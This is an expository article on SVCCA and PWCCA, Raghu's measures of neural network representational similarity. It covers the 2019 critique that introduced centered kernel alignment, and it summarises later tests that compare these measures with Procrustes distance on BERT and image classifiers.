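# Critiques and successors of SVCCA and PWCCA, Maithra Raghu's measures of neural network similarity

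## How SVCCA and PWCCA compare two networks

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each made of many simple units called neurons. For every input, each neuron produces a number, its activation. Two networks can learn the same task equally well but process their inputs differently. To compare them, researchers use a similarity measure, which turns the activations of two layers into a single score. Maithra Raghu, then at Google Brain and Cornell University, and her co-authors proposed two such measures in 2017 and 2018, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) and PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA). Both build on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique that Harold Hotelling published in 1936, and both drew serious criticism in 2019.

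The neurons in a layer have no meaningful order. Swapping two of them, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Comparing two networks neuron by neuron therefore doesn't reliably measure their similarity, since the twelfth neuron of one has no reason to resemble the twelfth neuron of the other.

Searching for each neuron's best match helps only partly. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. Their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, yet 17% of the neurons in the first layer of one network did not correlate above 0.5 with any neuron in another. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Language models also seem to have few matches.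 Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds of GPT-2 and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently respond to the same inputs across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) puts the share at nearly 6% after 300,000 training steps.

Li and colleagues suspected that networks share groups of neurons more than single neurons, and SVCCA starts from this idea. For example, one network might use six neurons to represent human faces and another might use five. The two groups could cover the same range of patterns even though one neuron has no match.

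### Representations and what a measure should ignore

SVCCA and PWCCA compare a layer from one network with a layer from another, using their activations on the same n inputs. The first layer's activations form a matrix X, called its representation, with a row for each input and a column for each of the layer's p neurons. The second layer gives a matrix Y, which may have a different number of columns, but its rows must correspond to the same inputs in the same order. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) represents each neuron by its column of n responses and the layer by the subspace those columns span, which is the set of all response patterns that a weighted sum of the neurons can produce.

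A measure is invariant to a change if the change never alters the score. Much of the later dispute is about which invariances a measure should have. Suppose a layer with two neurons has activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) on three inputs. The first activation is 3 units from the second and 4 from the third, and the second and third are 5 apart.

- **Uniform scaling** multiplies every activation by the same positive number. Doubling everything gives distances of 6, 8 and 10, so the proportions survive.
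- **An orthogonal transformation** rotates or reflects the space of activations. In symbols, X becomes XU, where UᵀU is the identity matrix. The distances stay at 3, 4 and 5. Reordering the neurons is a special case.
- **An invertible linear transformation** is any reversible remixing of the neurons: X becomes XA for some invertible matrix A. This allows unequal stretching. Multiply the first neuron by 10 and the distances become 30, 4 and about 30.3. The third input used to be the farther of the two from the first, and now it is much the nearer.

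Invertible linear transformations include the other two kinds, so a measure that ignores all of them ignores a great deal. Raghu and colleagues wanted such a measure, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning. The next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β its offsets and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If XA replaces X and A⁻¹W replaces W, the output is identical, because XA·A⁻¹W = XW. In the two-neuron example, the next layer only has to divide its weights on the first neuron by 10. The argument is that a change the next layer can cancel this easily should not count as a difference between networks. It considers only what a finished network computes and leaves aside how training got there.

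### SVCCA step by step

SVCCA first subtracts each column's mean and then applies a singular value decomposition to each matrix separately. This finds the layer's principal components, directions in activation space ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The method keeps the top components, enough to explain 99% of the variance, and drops the rest as probable noise. (The paper's appendix actually applies the 99% rule to the sum of the singular values, while variance goes with their squares. The appendix version is stricter about dropping things. With singular values of 10 and 1, the first direction holds 99% of the variance but only 91% of the sum.)

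Next comes CCA. It looks for one weighted sum of the kept directions in X and one in Y whose values across the n inputs correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all choices of the weights w and v.

It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and carries on until the smaller layer runs out of directions. The result is a list of c correlations between 0 and 1. The SVCCA score is their plain average:

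SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c.

SVCCA applies a singular value decomposition before CCA because CCA alone does not distinguish useful directions from noise. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a layer A with 50 directions and two larger layers, B and C, with 200 each. Both contain A's 50 directions, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful in C. CCA returns the same correlations for A against B as for A against C. The decomposition reduces B to about 50 directions, but not C. The averaged score would still be 1 in both cases because it divides by the size of the smaller layer, so the difference shows up only in the number of directions kept.

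Plain CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA's first step removes this invariance unless truncation keeps the same subspace. Stretching a low-variance direction far enough can bring it within the 99% threshold. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, accordingly lists SVCCA as invariant to orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling, but not to invertible linear transformations in general.

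### PWCCA and the weighting of directions

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) criticised the plain average for treating all c directions as equally important, when many may be noise. To test this, they compared layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. They then followed the 100 directions that were most stable by mid-training and the 100 that were least stable. The first group stayed stable, while the second quickly lost its correlation with the layer. Averaging over all directions therefore tends to understate how similar two layers are.

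PWCCA replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Write hᵢ for the values that the i-th CCA direction in X takes across the n inputs, scaled to length one, and xⱼ for the column of neuron j. The weight is the sum, over all neurons, of the absolute size of each neuron's projection onto that direction:

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, and PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

A direction that accounts for a lot of the layer's activity gets a large weight. If two directions have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 and the first has 80% of the weight, the score is 0.74, whereas the plain mean is 0.5. Morcos and colleagues mostly report the CCA distance, which is one minus this score.

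PWCCA's weights come from X alone, so comparing X with Y can give a different number from comparing Y with X. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this makes it a "pseudo-distance". The weights also depend on how the neurons are aligned, so even rotating the layer can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as invariant to neither invertible linear nor orthogonal transformations, although invariance to invertible linear transformations was the original argument for using CCA.

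Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA's weighting on synthetic data with a known answer. They generated 200 artificial neurons over 2,000 datapoints. Between 20 and 199 of the neurons carried signal, and the rest carried low-magnitude noise. A second layer contained the same signal, randomly rotated, plus fresh noise. As the share of signal fell, the plain CCA average increasingly underestimated the common structure. PWCCA remained fairly accurate, and SVCCA's accuracy fell between the two. The test favours both methods because they assume that noise is small, and here it was small by construction. notebook.community's *Introduction*, a copy of the tutorial for the papers' code, describes both methods as heuristics and warns that low-variance directions may matter in some networks.

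An anonymous NIPS reviewer of *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) asked why PWCCA's weights were needed if SVCCA's singular value decomposition had already removed the noise. The practical reason seems to be that PWCCA doesn't require the user to choose a cut-off. The tutorial uses 10,000 test images to compare a 500-neuron layer in two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As a baseline, it also scores random matrices of the same size.

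| Measure | Two MNIST networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CCA average | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| SVCCA, keeping 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The same pair of layers looks fairly different or fairly similar depending on how the correlations are averaged. The SVCCA figure also depends on a hand-picked cutoff of 20 directions, which hold only about half of the summed singular values, far below the 99% threshold.

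### Turning a convolutional layer into a matrix

Most of the experiments used convolutional networks, where a layer applies the same c filters at every position of a grid of height h and width w. Each input therefore yields h × w × c activations, which can be arranged into rows and columns in more than one way. When Raghu and colleagues compare a layer with another version of itself, they treat each position as a separate datapoint, which gives n × h × w rows and c columns. When they compare different layers, they treat each filter at each position as a separate neuron, which gives n rows and p = h × w × c columns. Morcos and colleagues average each filter's activations over all positions, leaving n rows and c columns.

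The choice greatly affects p. notebook.community's *CCA for Convolutional Layers*, a companion tutorial, uses 1,000 images and a layer of 64 filters on a 16 × 16 grid. Treating positions as datapoints gives a matrix of 256,000 by 64, averaging over positions gives 1,000 by 64, and flattening the layer would give 1,000 by 16,384. The flattened matrix is a problem for CCA, which can always find combinations of neurons that correlate by chance when there are many neurons and few datapoints. The introductory tutorial recommends five to ten times more datapoints than neurons. Even with 2,000 datapoints, random layers of 100 and 50 neurons score 0.21.

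### What the two papers found

Raghu and colleagues first asked how many directions a layer needs. They trained two convolutional networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and ran SVCCA on matching layers. They then projected a layer's output onto its top few SVCCA directions and ran the rest of the network without retraining. For a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the accuracy of the whole layer. Matching that accuracy by keeping individual neurons, either random ones or the most active, took far more of them.

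That is good evidence that the layer's useful content is low-dimensional, but weaker evidence that comparing the networks found the right directions. A referee in NIPS's reviews of *SVCCA* (2017) asked for a baseline using the principal components of a single network, but the published experiment compares the directions only with sets of neurons.

The second finding was that layers near the input broadly reached their final form first. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer at many points in training with its own final state, in a convolutional network and in a residual network (one with shortcuts that skip layers). The result led them to propose Freeze Training, which stops updating these layers before training ends. It saved computation and, averaged over ten runs, also improved accuracy on new images.

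The same NIPS referee wondered whether early layers converge first only because they have fewer parameters in a convolutional network. Morcos and colleagues later saw the same order in recurrent networks trained on text, so convolution is probably not the explanation. Ordinary cosine and Euclidean distances also showed this order, though with more noise, so this is the finding that depends least on CCA.

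The 2018 paper then compared networks that generalize with networks that can only memorize. Morcos and colleagues trained two groups of five networks with identical architectures on CIFAR-10, one group on the true labels and the other on a single set of random labels. All reached near-zero training error. In the early layers, every pair was about equally similar under PWCCA. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more alike than those trained on random labels. The memorizing networks were as different from each other as from the generalizing ones, despite sharing every label. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) suggests that there are many ways to memorize a dataset and fewer ways to learn something that generalizes. Unweighted CCA and SVCCA gave the same broad pattern, so the result does not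 depend on PWCCA's weighting, but cosine and Euclidean distance did not show it.

Wider networks also learned more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the standard size to seven times it, and compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer so that size alone would not skew the result. The average CCA distance fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest networks to 0.28 for the widest. Before training, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect comes from learning.

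Wider networks were also more accurate, and across pairs of networks the correlation between CCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggested that one might predict test accuracy from the training data alone, by measuring the similarity of networks trained from a few different seeds. The NIPS referee was not convinced. The doubt is justified because width affects both similarity and accuracy, so the two would correlate even if similarity had no bearing on accuracy among networks of the same width. Ruling this out would require networks of equal width but different accuracy, and the published plot still varies the width. In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture at various learning rates. The networks formed five clusters by CCA distance, which matched their learning rates, although many of them reached similar test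 accuracy.

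## The 2019 critique and centered kernel alignment

The main criticism of SVCCA and PWCCA came from Raghu's own lab, Google Brain. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues there argued that a similarity measure should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform scaling of a layer, but not every invertible linear transformation. They showed that a measure that ignores all such transformations stops working when a layer has too many neurons, and argued that it discards useful information even when it works. They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a replacement.

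### When every layer gets the same score

Their Theorem 1 concerns layers with at least as many neurons as inputs (p ≥ n). Suppose X and Y are n × p matrices of activations from two networks, and both have full rank, so that no input's row is a weighted sum of the other rows. If a similarity measure s is invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z, regardless of what the two networks have learned.

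To prove this, add p − n rows to X, all perpendicular to the existing ones, to get a square invertible matrix X′. Do the same with Y to get Y′, and let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then A is invertible and X′A = Y′. The top n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so Y is an invertible linear transformation of X's neurons. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

An example with two inputs and two neurons shows the problem. Suppose one layer has activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the two inputs, and another has (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). The first layer separates the inputs clearly and the second barely separates them, yet an invertible matrix turns one into the other. CCA gives any two full-rank layers of this kind a score of 1, because linear combinations of each layer's neurons can produce every possible pattern of responses. PWCCA is not invariant to invertible linear transformations in general, but it also gives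 1 here because it averages correlations that all equal 1. SVCCA can score below 1 only if its first step drops enough directions.

Real networks easily reach this regime. A convolutional layer with 16 filters on a 32 × 32 grid has 16,384 activations per image when flattened, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. Using more images helps, but there may not be enough. Some of the networks Kornblith and colleagues trained have 96 filters at that resolution, or 98,304 activations per image, while the whole training set has 50,000 images. They point out that it would be odd for a similarity measure to require more examples than the network needed for training.

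The theorem does not touch the results of Morcos and colleagues, whose averaging over positions usually leaves far fewer columns than images.

### Why the scale of a direction matters

Raghu and colleagues wanted to ignore linear transformations because the next layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues reply that these transformations affect training. In a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Suppose the inputs have two principal components with eigenvalues 9 and 1, which measure how much the inputs vary along each component. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.1 along the first component and by 0.9 along the second. After ten steps, almost none of the first error remains, but 35% of the second does. Rescaling the inputs so that both eigenvalues are 1 removes this difference without adding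 information. If training stops early, the original and rescaled inputs therefore lead to different solutions.

Rotating the inputs changes none of these speeds. Similarly, when a neural network's random initial weights favour no direction, applying a fixed rotation to its activations does not change the distribution of possible training runs, but applying an arbitrary linear transformation does.

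The scale of a direction also seems to carry information that networks share. When Kornblith and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along a layer's two largest principal components, the images fell into similar arrangements in two networks trained from different seeds. Distances between examples depend mostly on these large components, so they are similar across networks too. These distances are also useful in practice, for example in style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. A measure that ignores scale gives two networks the same score whether they match only in their large components or only in their small ones.

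Mutual information, which measures how much one set of variables reveals about another, has still broader invariance. It doesn't change under any invertible transformation, linear or not. In a fully invertible network, where one can recover the input from any layer, the mutual information between any two layers is the same, so it can't distinguish an early layer from a late one.

I think these arguments establish less than they first appear to.

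Kornblith and colleagues show that ignoring scale discards something networks have in common, but a small component can still carry information that the next layer uses. They themselves call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should focus on.

### How linear CKA works

CKA compares examples with each other inside each network, then checks whether the same examples are alike in both networks, without trying to match neurons. Neuroscientists had already used this approach to compare brain areas, individuals and species. The linear version of CKA has four steps.

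1. Subtract each column's mean from X and Y.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is an n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the layer's activations on examples i and j.
3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)². The result is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent.
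4. Normalize, so that the overall size of the activations drops out:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

The score runs from 0 to 1 and behaves like the cosine of the angle between the two tables. Both tables are n × n, so the layers can have different numbers of neurons, and nothing breaks down when p exceeds n. The sum in the third step also equals the sum of squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. This gives a shorter formula:

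linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

If we compare the earlier layer, with activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), with a copy in which the first neuron's activations are multiplied by ten, CCA gives 1 because the copy is an invertible linear transformation of the original. Linear CKA gives 0.66. Both measures give 1 for a copy that is only rotated or uniformly enlarged.

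The formula for linear CKA was already known as the RV coefficient, which statisticians proposed in 1976, and as Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951. Kornblith and colleagues also tried replacing the dot product in the tables with the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, which turns the distance d between two examples into a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²). A smaller σ puts more emphasis on close neighbours. They set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, and in most experiments the results resembled those of linear CKA.

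### CKA as a weighted form of CCA

CKA and CCA look unrelated, but one can write both in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ hold the values of X's i-th component across the n inputs, scaled to length one, and let λᵢ be its eigenvalue. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y, and let p₁ be the number of neurons in the smaller layer. Averaging the squared CCA correlations, a common alternative to the plain average, gives

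mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁,

while

linear CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Both formulas use the same overlaps ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩². CCA weights them equally, while CKA weights each by the variance of both components.

Suppose two layers, each with two neurons, both have eigenvalues 9 and 1. They share either only the strong direction or only the weak one, and their other directions are unrelated. CKA's denominator is √82 · √82 = 82 in both cases. Its numerator is 9 × 9 = 81 if they share the strong direction and 1 × 1 = 1 if they share the weak one.

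| Measure | Only the strong direction shared | Only the weak direction shared |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Linear regression | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.988 | 0.012 |

The linear regression score is the share of X's variance that weighted sums of Y's neurons can explain. Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring both PWCCA's correlations and the projections in its weights turns it into exactly this score. PWCCA and linear regression take their weights from X alone, whereas CKA uses the variances of both layers and so gives the same score in either order. Because CKA gives high-variance components so much weight, a difference confined to low-variance components hardly changes the score.

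CCA and CKA are the two ends of a continuous family. Canonical ridge, a regularized version of CCA, adds a penalty that discounts low-variance directions. With no penalty it is ordinary CCA, and as the penalty on both layers grows without limit, a suitably normalized version becomes linear CKA. Penalizing only one layer leads to linear regression. SVCCA and PWCCA were already trying to discount low-variance directions, so the dispute is partly about how strongly to do it.

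### The layer-matching test

To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues proposed what they call a sanity check. If two networks have the same architecture but are trained from different seeds, then under a good measure, each layer of the first should be most similar to the layer in the same position in the second.

They trained ten small ten-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and compared every layer except the output layer, so guessing would succeed about one time in nine. They used the training images for the comparison because CCA does better with more examples. In an appendix, they repeated the test on ten Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, alternating between attention, which mixes information between words, and a feed-forward step, which processes each word separately. They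 took activations from four positions within each sublayer. The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformer: after layer norm | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
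| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 × median) | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

CKA far outperformed SVCCA and PWCCA on the convolutional networks. PWCCA did no better than chance, and Kornblith and colleagues found no SVCCA threshold that revealed the layer structure. Normalization is essential to CKA, because HSIC, which is CKA without that final step, matched only 22.2% of layers.

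The Transformer results are much less one-sided. Every measure passed. PWCCA, and even the plain CCA average, beat linear CKA at three of the four positions. CCA has the same invariance in both experiments, so it is hard to blame its failure on that invariance alone.

The number of neurons is a more likely cause. When flattened, the first convolutional layers have 16,384 columns, compared with 50,000 training images. That many random columns would explain about a third of the variance in any pattern of responses by chance, and this baseline falls in the smaller layers further on. Differences in layer size could therefore obscure real similarity. The Transformer layers all have the same width, and they have far fewer neurons than the 75,804 words and word fragments used as examples. The experiments don't vary the number of neurons separately, so they don't test this explanation.

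CCA's invariance did hide a pattern in the Transformers, though. One operation in each sublayer multiplies every neuron by its own learned factor, and CCA scores are identical before and after it, as the 85.3 in both columns shows. CKA applied after this operation showed that attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers more than feed-forward ones, and the same pattern appeared across seeds. The other measures did not show it when applied after the operation.

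### Which earlier findings held up

Measurements with CKA confirmed that wider networks learn more similar representations, as Morcos and colleagues had found with PWCCA. They also showed that early layers reach high similarity at smaller widths than later layers do. The first finding is more credible because two measures with such different weightings agree on it.

CKA showed clear correspondences throughout networks trained from different seeds, including in the middle layers, where earlier work had found less similarity. Using SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues had found that the first and last layers were similar and the middle ones less so. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They looked for a group of neurons in each network such that weighted sums of either group could reproduce every neuron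 in the other, within a set error. Their algorithm starts with all the neurons and repeatedly removes those that can't be reproduced, until all that remain can be. In almost all convolutional layers, few neurons remained.

This overturned the conclusion that middle layers have little in common, though the measurements behind it may still hold. Wang and colleagues set the permitted error relative to each neuron's own activity, so a weakly active neuron counts as much as a strong one, whereas CKA mostly reflects the largest components. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the components two networks share were mainly the largest, and far fewer than the layer's neurons. In the final pooling layer, which has 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Two networks can share these few strong directions and still differ in most of the others.

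Kornblith and colleagues supported one of their CKA findings with a separate test. When they made a convolutional network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and the classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The extra depth also lowered the network's own accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 94.8% at twice the original depth.

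### Raghu's own use of CKA

Raghu began using CKA within months, at first alongside CCA. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) studied a method that prepares a network to learn new tasks from a few examples, and measured how much each layer changes when the network adapts to a task. CCA similarity between a layer's representations before and after adaptation was above 0.9 in the convolutional layers and below 0.5 in the output layer. CKA, computed as a further check, showed the same pattern.

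By 2020 CKA had become the main measure. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) investigated why networks lose accuracy on an old task when they learn a new one. Using CKA, they found that the layers near the output changed most. Resetting those layers to their earlier weights restored much of the lost accuracy, which supports the finding independently of CKA. They explain their choice of measure by noting that neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence. They write that SVCCA deals with this by aligning neurons through linear transformations, while CKA is invariant to orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling but not to arbitrary linear transformations. They do not call SVCCA's approach a fault.

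Later that year, in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) were more explicit about why they chose linear CKA. It had reliably identified corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds, where several other measures had not. They cite the layer-matching test for this but don't mention the closer results on Transformers. They also developed a version that averages HSIC over small batches of examples, since ordinary CKA needs the activations for the whole dataset in memory.

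Raghu, Unterthiner, Kornblith and colleagues used this batch version again in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) to compare convolutional networks with vision Transformers. They give two reasons for using CKA. A layer's features are spread over many neurons, which makes direct comparison difficult, and CKA's invariance to orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling makes comparison across networks meaningful. They also acknowledge that CKA reduces each comparison to a single number, and that finer-grained methods might reveal differences it misses.

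## Testing similarity measures against what networks do

The layer-matching test assumes that layers in the same position should be alike, whatever the seed. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed instead to check similarity measures against what networks do. They judge a measure by its sensitivity, meaning that its score responds to changes that affect a network's behaviour, and its specificity, meaning that its score stays the same under changes that don't. A measure needs both, since one that always returned the same number would be perfectly specific but useless.

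Ding and colleagues tested linear CKA, PWCCA and a much older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It measures the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other. A general method for finding the best rotation appeared in 1966, but the SVCCA and PWCCA papers don't mention the measure, and Kornblith and colleagues discuss it only in an appendix. Ding and colleagues converted CKA and PWCCA scores into distances by subtracting them from one.

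### Two warm-up tests on BERT

Both warm-up tests use BERT, a Transformer language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons.

The first test is about specificity. Networks that differ only in seed make highly correlated predictions on ordinary inputs, so one might expect their corresponding layers to be close. Ding and colleagues measured the distance from each layer of one BERT model to every layer of the same model and of a second model with another seed, averaging over five pairs of models. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was farther from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing layer 7 of the first model closer to layer 7 of the second than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance fell between the two and could distinguish layers only when they were at least four or five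 apart.

This doesn't contradict PWCCA's good results on Transformers in the layer-matching test. That test depends only on which layer of the second network is nearest, and layer 7 can be the nearest even if all of that network's layers are far away.

The second test measures sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and tracked probing accuracy, which is how often a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations correctly judged sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A deletion counted as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the distance between the same layer in two networks trained from different random seeds. In BERT's last layer, probing accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

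| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probing accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA distance stayed below the threshold until only about 23 of the 768 components remained. By then the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The result also bears on the 2019 dispute about scale. Deleting the smallest 55% of components lowered accuracy by five points, so small components can carry useful information. However, the threshold is a distance between seeds, so this test, like the first, assumes that differences between seeds are minor.

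### Ranking distances against differences in behaviour

Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitions with a numerical procedure.

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as seed or depth.
2. Measure one behaviour for each, such as probing accuracy, and take the most accurate as the reference.
3. For every representation, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
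4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the differences in accuracy.

A rank correlation of 1 means both lists put the representations in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Suppose three representations fall short of the reference by 2, 10 and 20 points. A measure that gives distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 scores 1, while one that gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.5. Because only the order counts, measures with different scales can be compared.

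The reference is the most accurate representation because two equally inaccurate networks can make different mistakes and so be far apart. Even a good measure should score well below 1, because its distances have to reflect every important difference between networks, and each test covers only one.

The first two language tests cover all 12 layers of ten BERT models. One uses the film-review task (SST-2), and the other uses QNLI, in which the classifier judges whether a sentence answers a question. The third test deletes between 0 and 767 components from a layer.

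The remaining tests concern out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs that differ in kind from the training data. They use BERT models fine-tuned (trained further) on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the HANS examples, the two sentences share their words but the second does not follow from the first, so a network that relies on shared words gets them wrong. The other two tests involve antonyms and numbers. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, averaged over layers where a test used several.

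| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth | Probing accuracy (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and depth | Probing accuracy (SST-2) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probing accuracy (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS accuracy | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonymy stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
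| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Average | | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |

The first three rows match the warm-up tests, with PWCCA weakest when depth varies and CKA weakest when components are missing. Procrustes distance ranks first only on the antonymy test, but it never ranks last, so it has the best average. The averages are too close to show which measure is best, especially since the first two rows use the same representations.

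The HANS row is the most informative. It covers 100 BERT models that started from the same pretrained network and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. They perform similarly on ordinary inputs, but their accuracy on the HANS examples ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary MNLI sentences alone, so the measures partly predicted how the networks would differ on inputs not used in the comparison.

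The average over layers hides a steep drop in CKA's correlation. In layers 6 and 7 it was about 0.65, slightly higher than for Procrustes and PWCCA. In the last layer it was only 0.192, compared with 0.465 for Procrustes and 0.574 for PWCCA. When Ding and colleagues resampled the networks 2,000 times, PWCCA reliably beat Procrustes and Procrustes reliably beat CKA in layers 8 to 12, but the differences were less consistent in earlier layers. The plain CCA average did slightly better than PWCCA in the last four layers, so PWCCA's weighting didn't help there.

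All the measures nearly failed the last two tests. On the numerical test, the correlations at most layers were indistinguishable from chance. The same happened with 100 small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on 19 kinds of corrupted image. The average correlation there was 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.057 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that two sources of random variation are harder to handle than one. They could not run PWCCA on any of the vision tasks because the layers had more neurons than there were images.

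### Why Procrustes distance is steadier

Before computing the distance, Ding and colleagues centre each representation and scale it to an overall size of one. The squared Procrustes distance is then

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YR‖² = 2 − 2 Σᵢ sᵢ,

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections R, and the sᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY. Each sᵢ measures how strongly the two representations vary together along one pair of matched directions. The result lies between 0 and 2. If one layer has fewer neurons, columns of zeros make up the difference.

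*Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that linear CKA and Procrustes distance depend on the same singular values, but linear CKA adds up their squares. Squaring gives the largest values more weight. The two measures have the same invariances, so the 2019 argument about invariance is no reason to prefer either one.

Suppose two layers share the same two directions, with singular values of (3, 1) in one layer and (3, 0.1) in the other. The CCA distance is 0 because CCA doesn't depend on the singular values. The CKA distance, which compares their squares (9 and 1 against 9 and 0.01), is about 0.006. The squared Procrustes distance, after normalization, is about 0.083.

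CKA and Procrustes distances have different scales, so this doesn't make Procrustes fourteen times as sensitive as CKA. Each needs its own baseline, such as the distance another change produces. If the stronger direction shrinks from 3 to 2 instead, the CKA distance is about 0.009 and the Procrustes distance about 0.020. Shrinking the strong direction by a third therefore produces a larger CKA distance than shrinking the weak one by nine-tenths, whereas the Procrustes distance is about four times as large for the change to the weak direction.

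*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports the same pattern in five sets of neural data. Altering one principal component at a time showed that CKA's extra squaring greatly increased the influence of the largest components.

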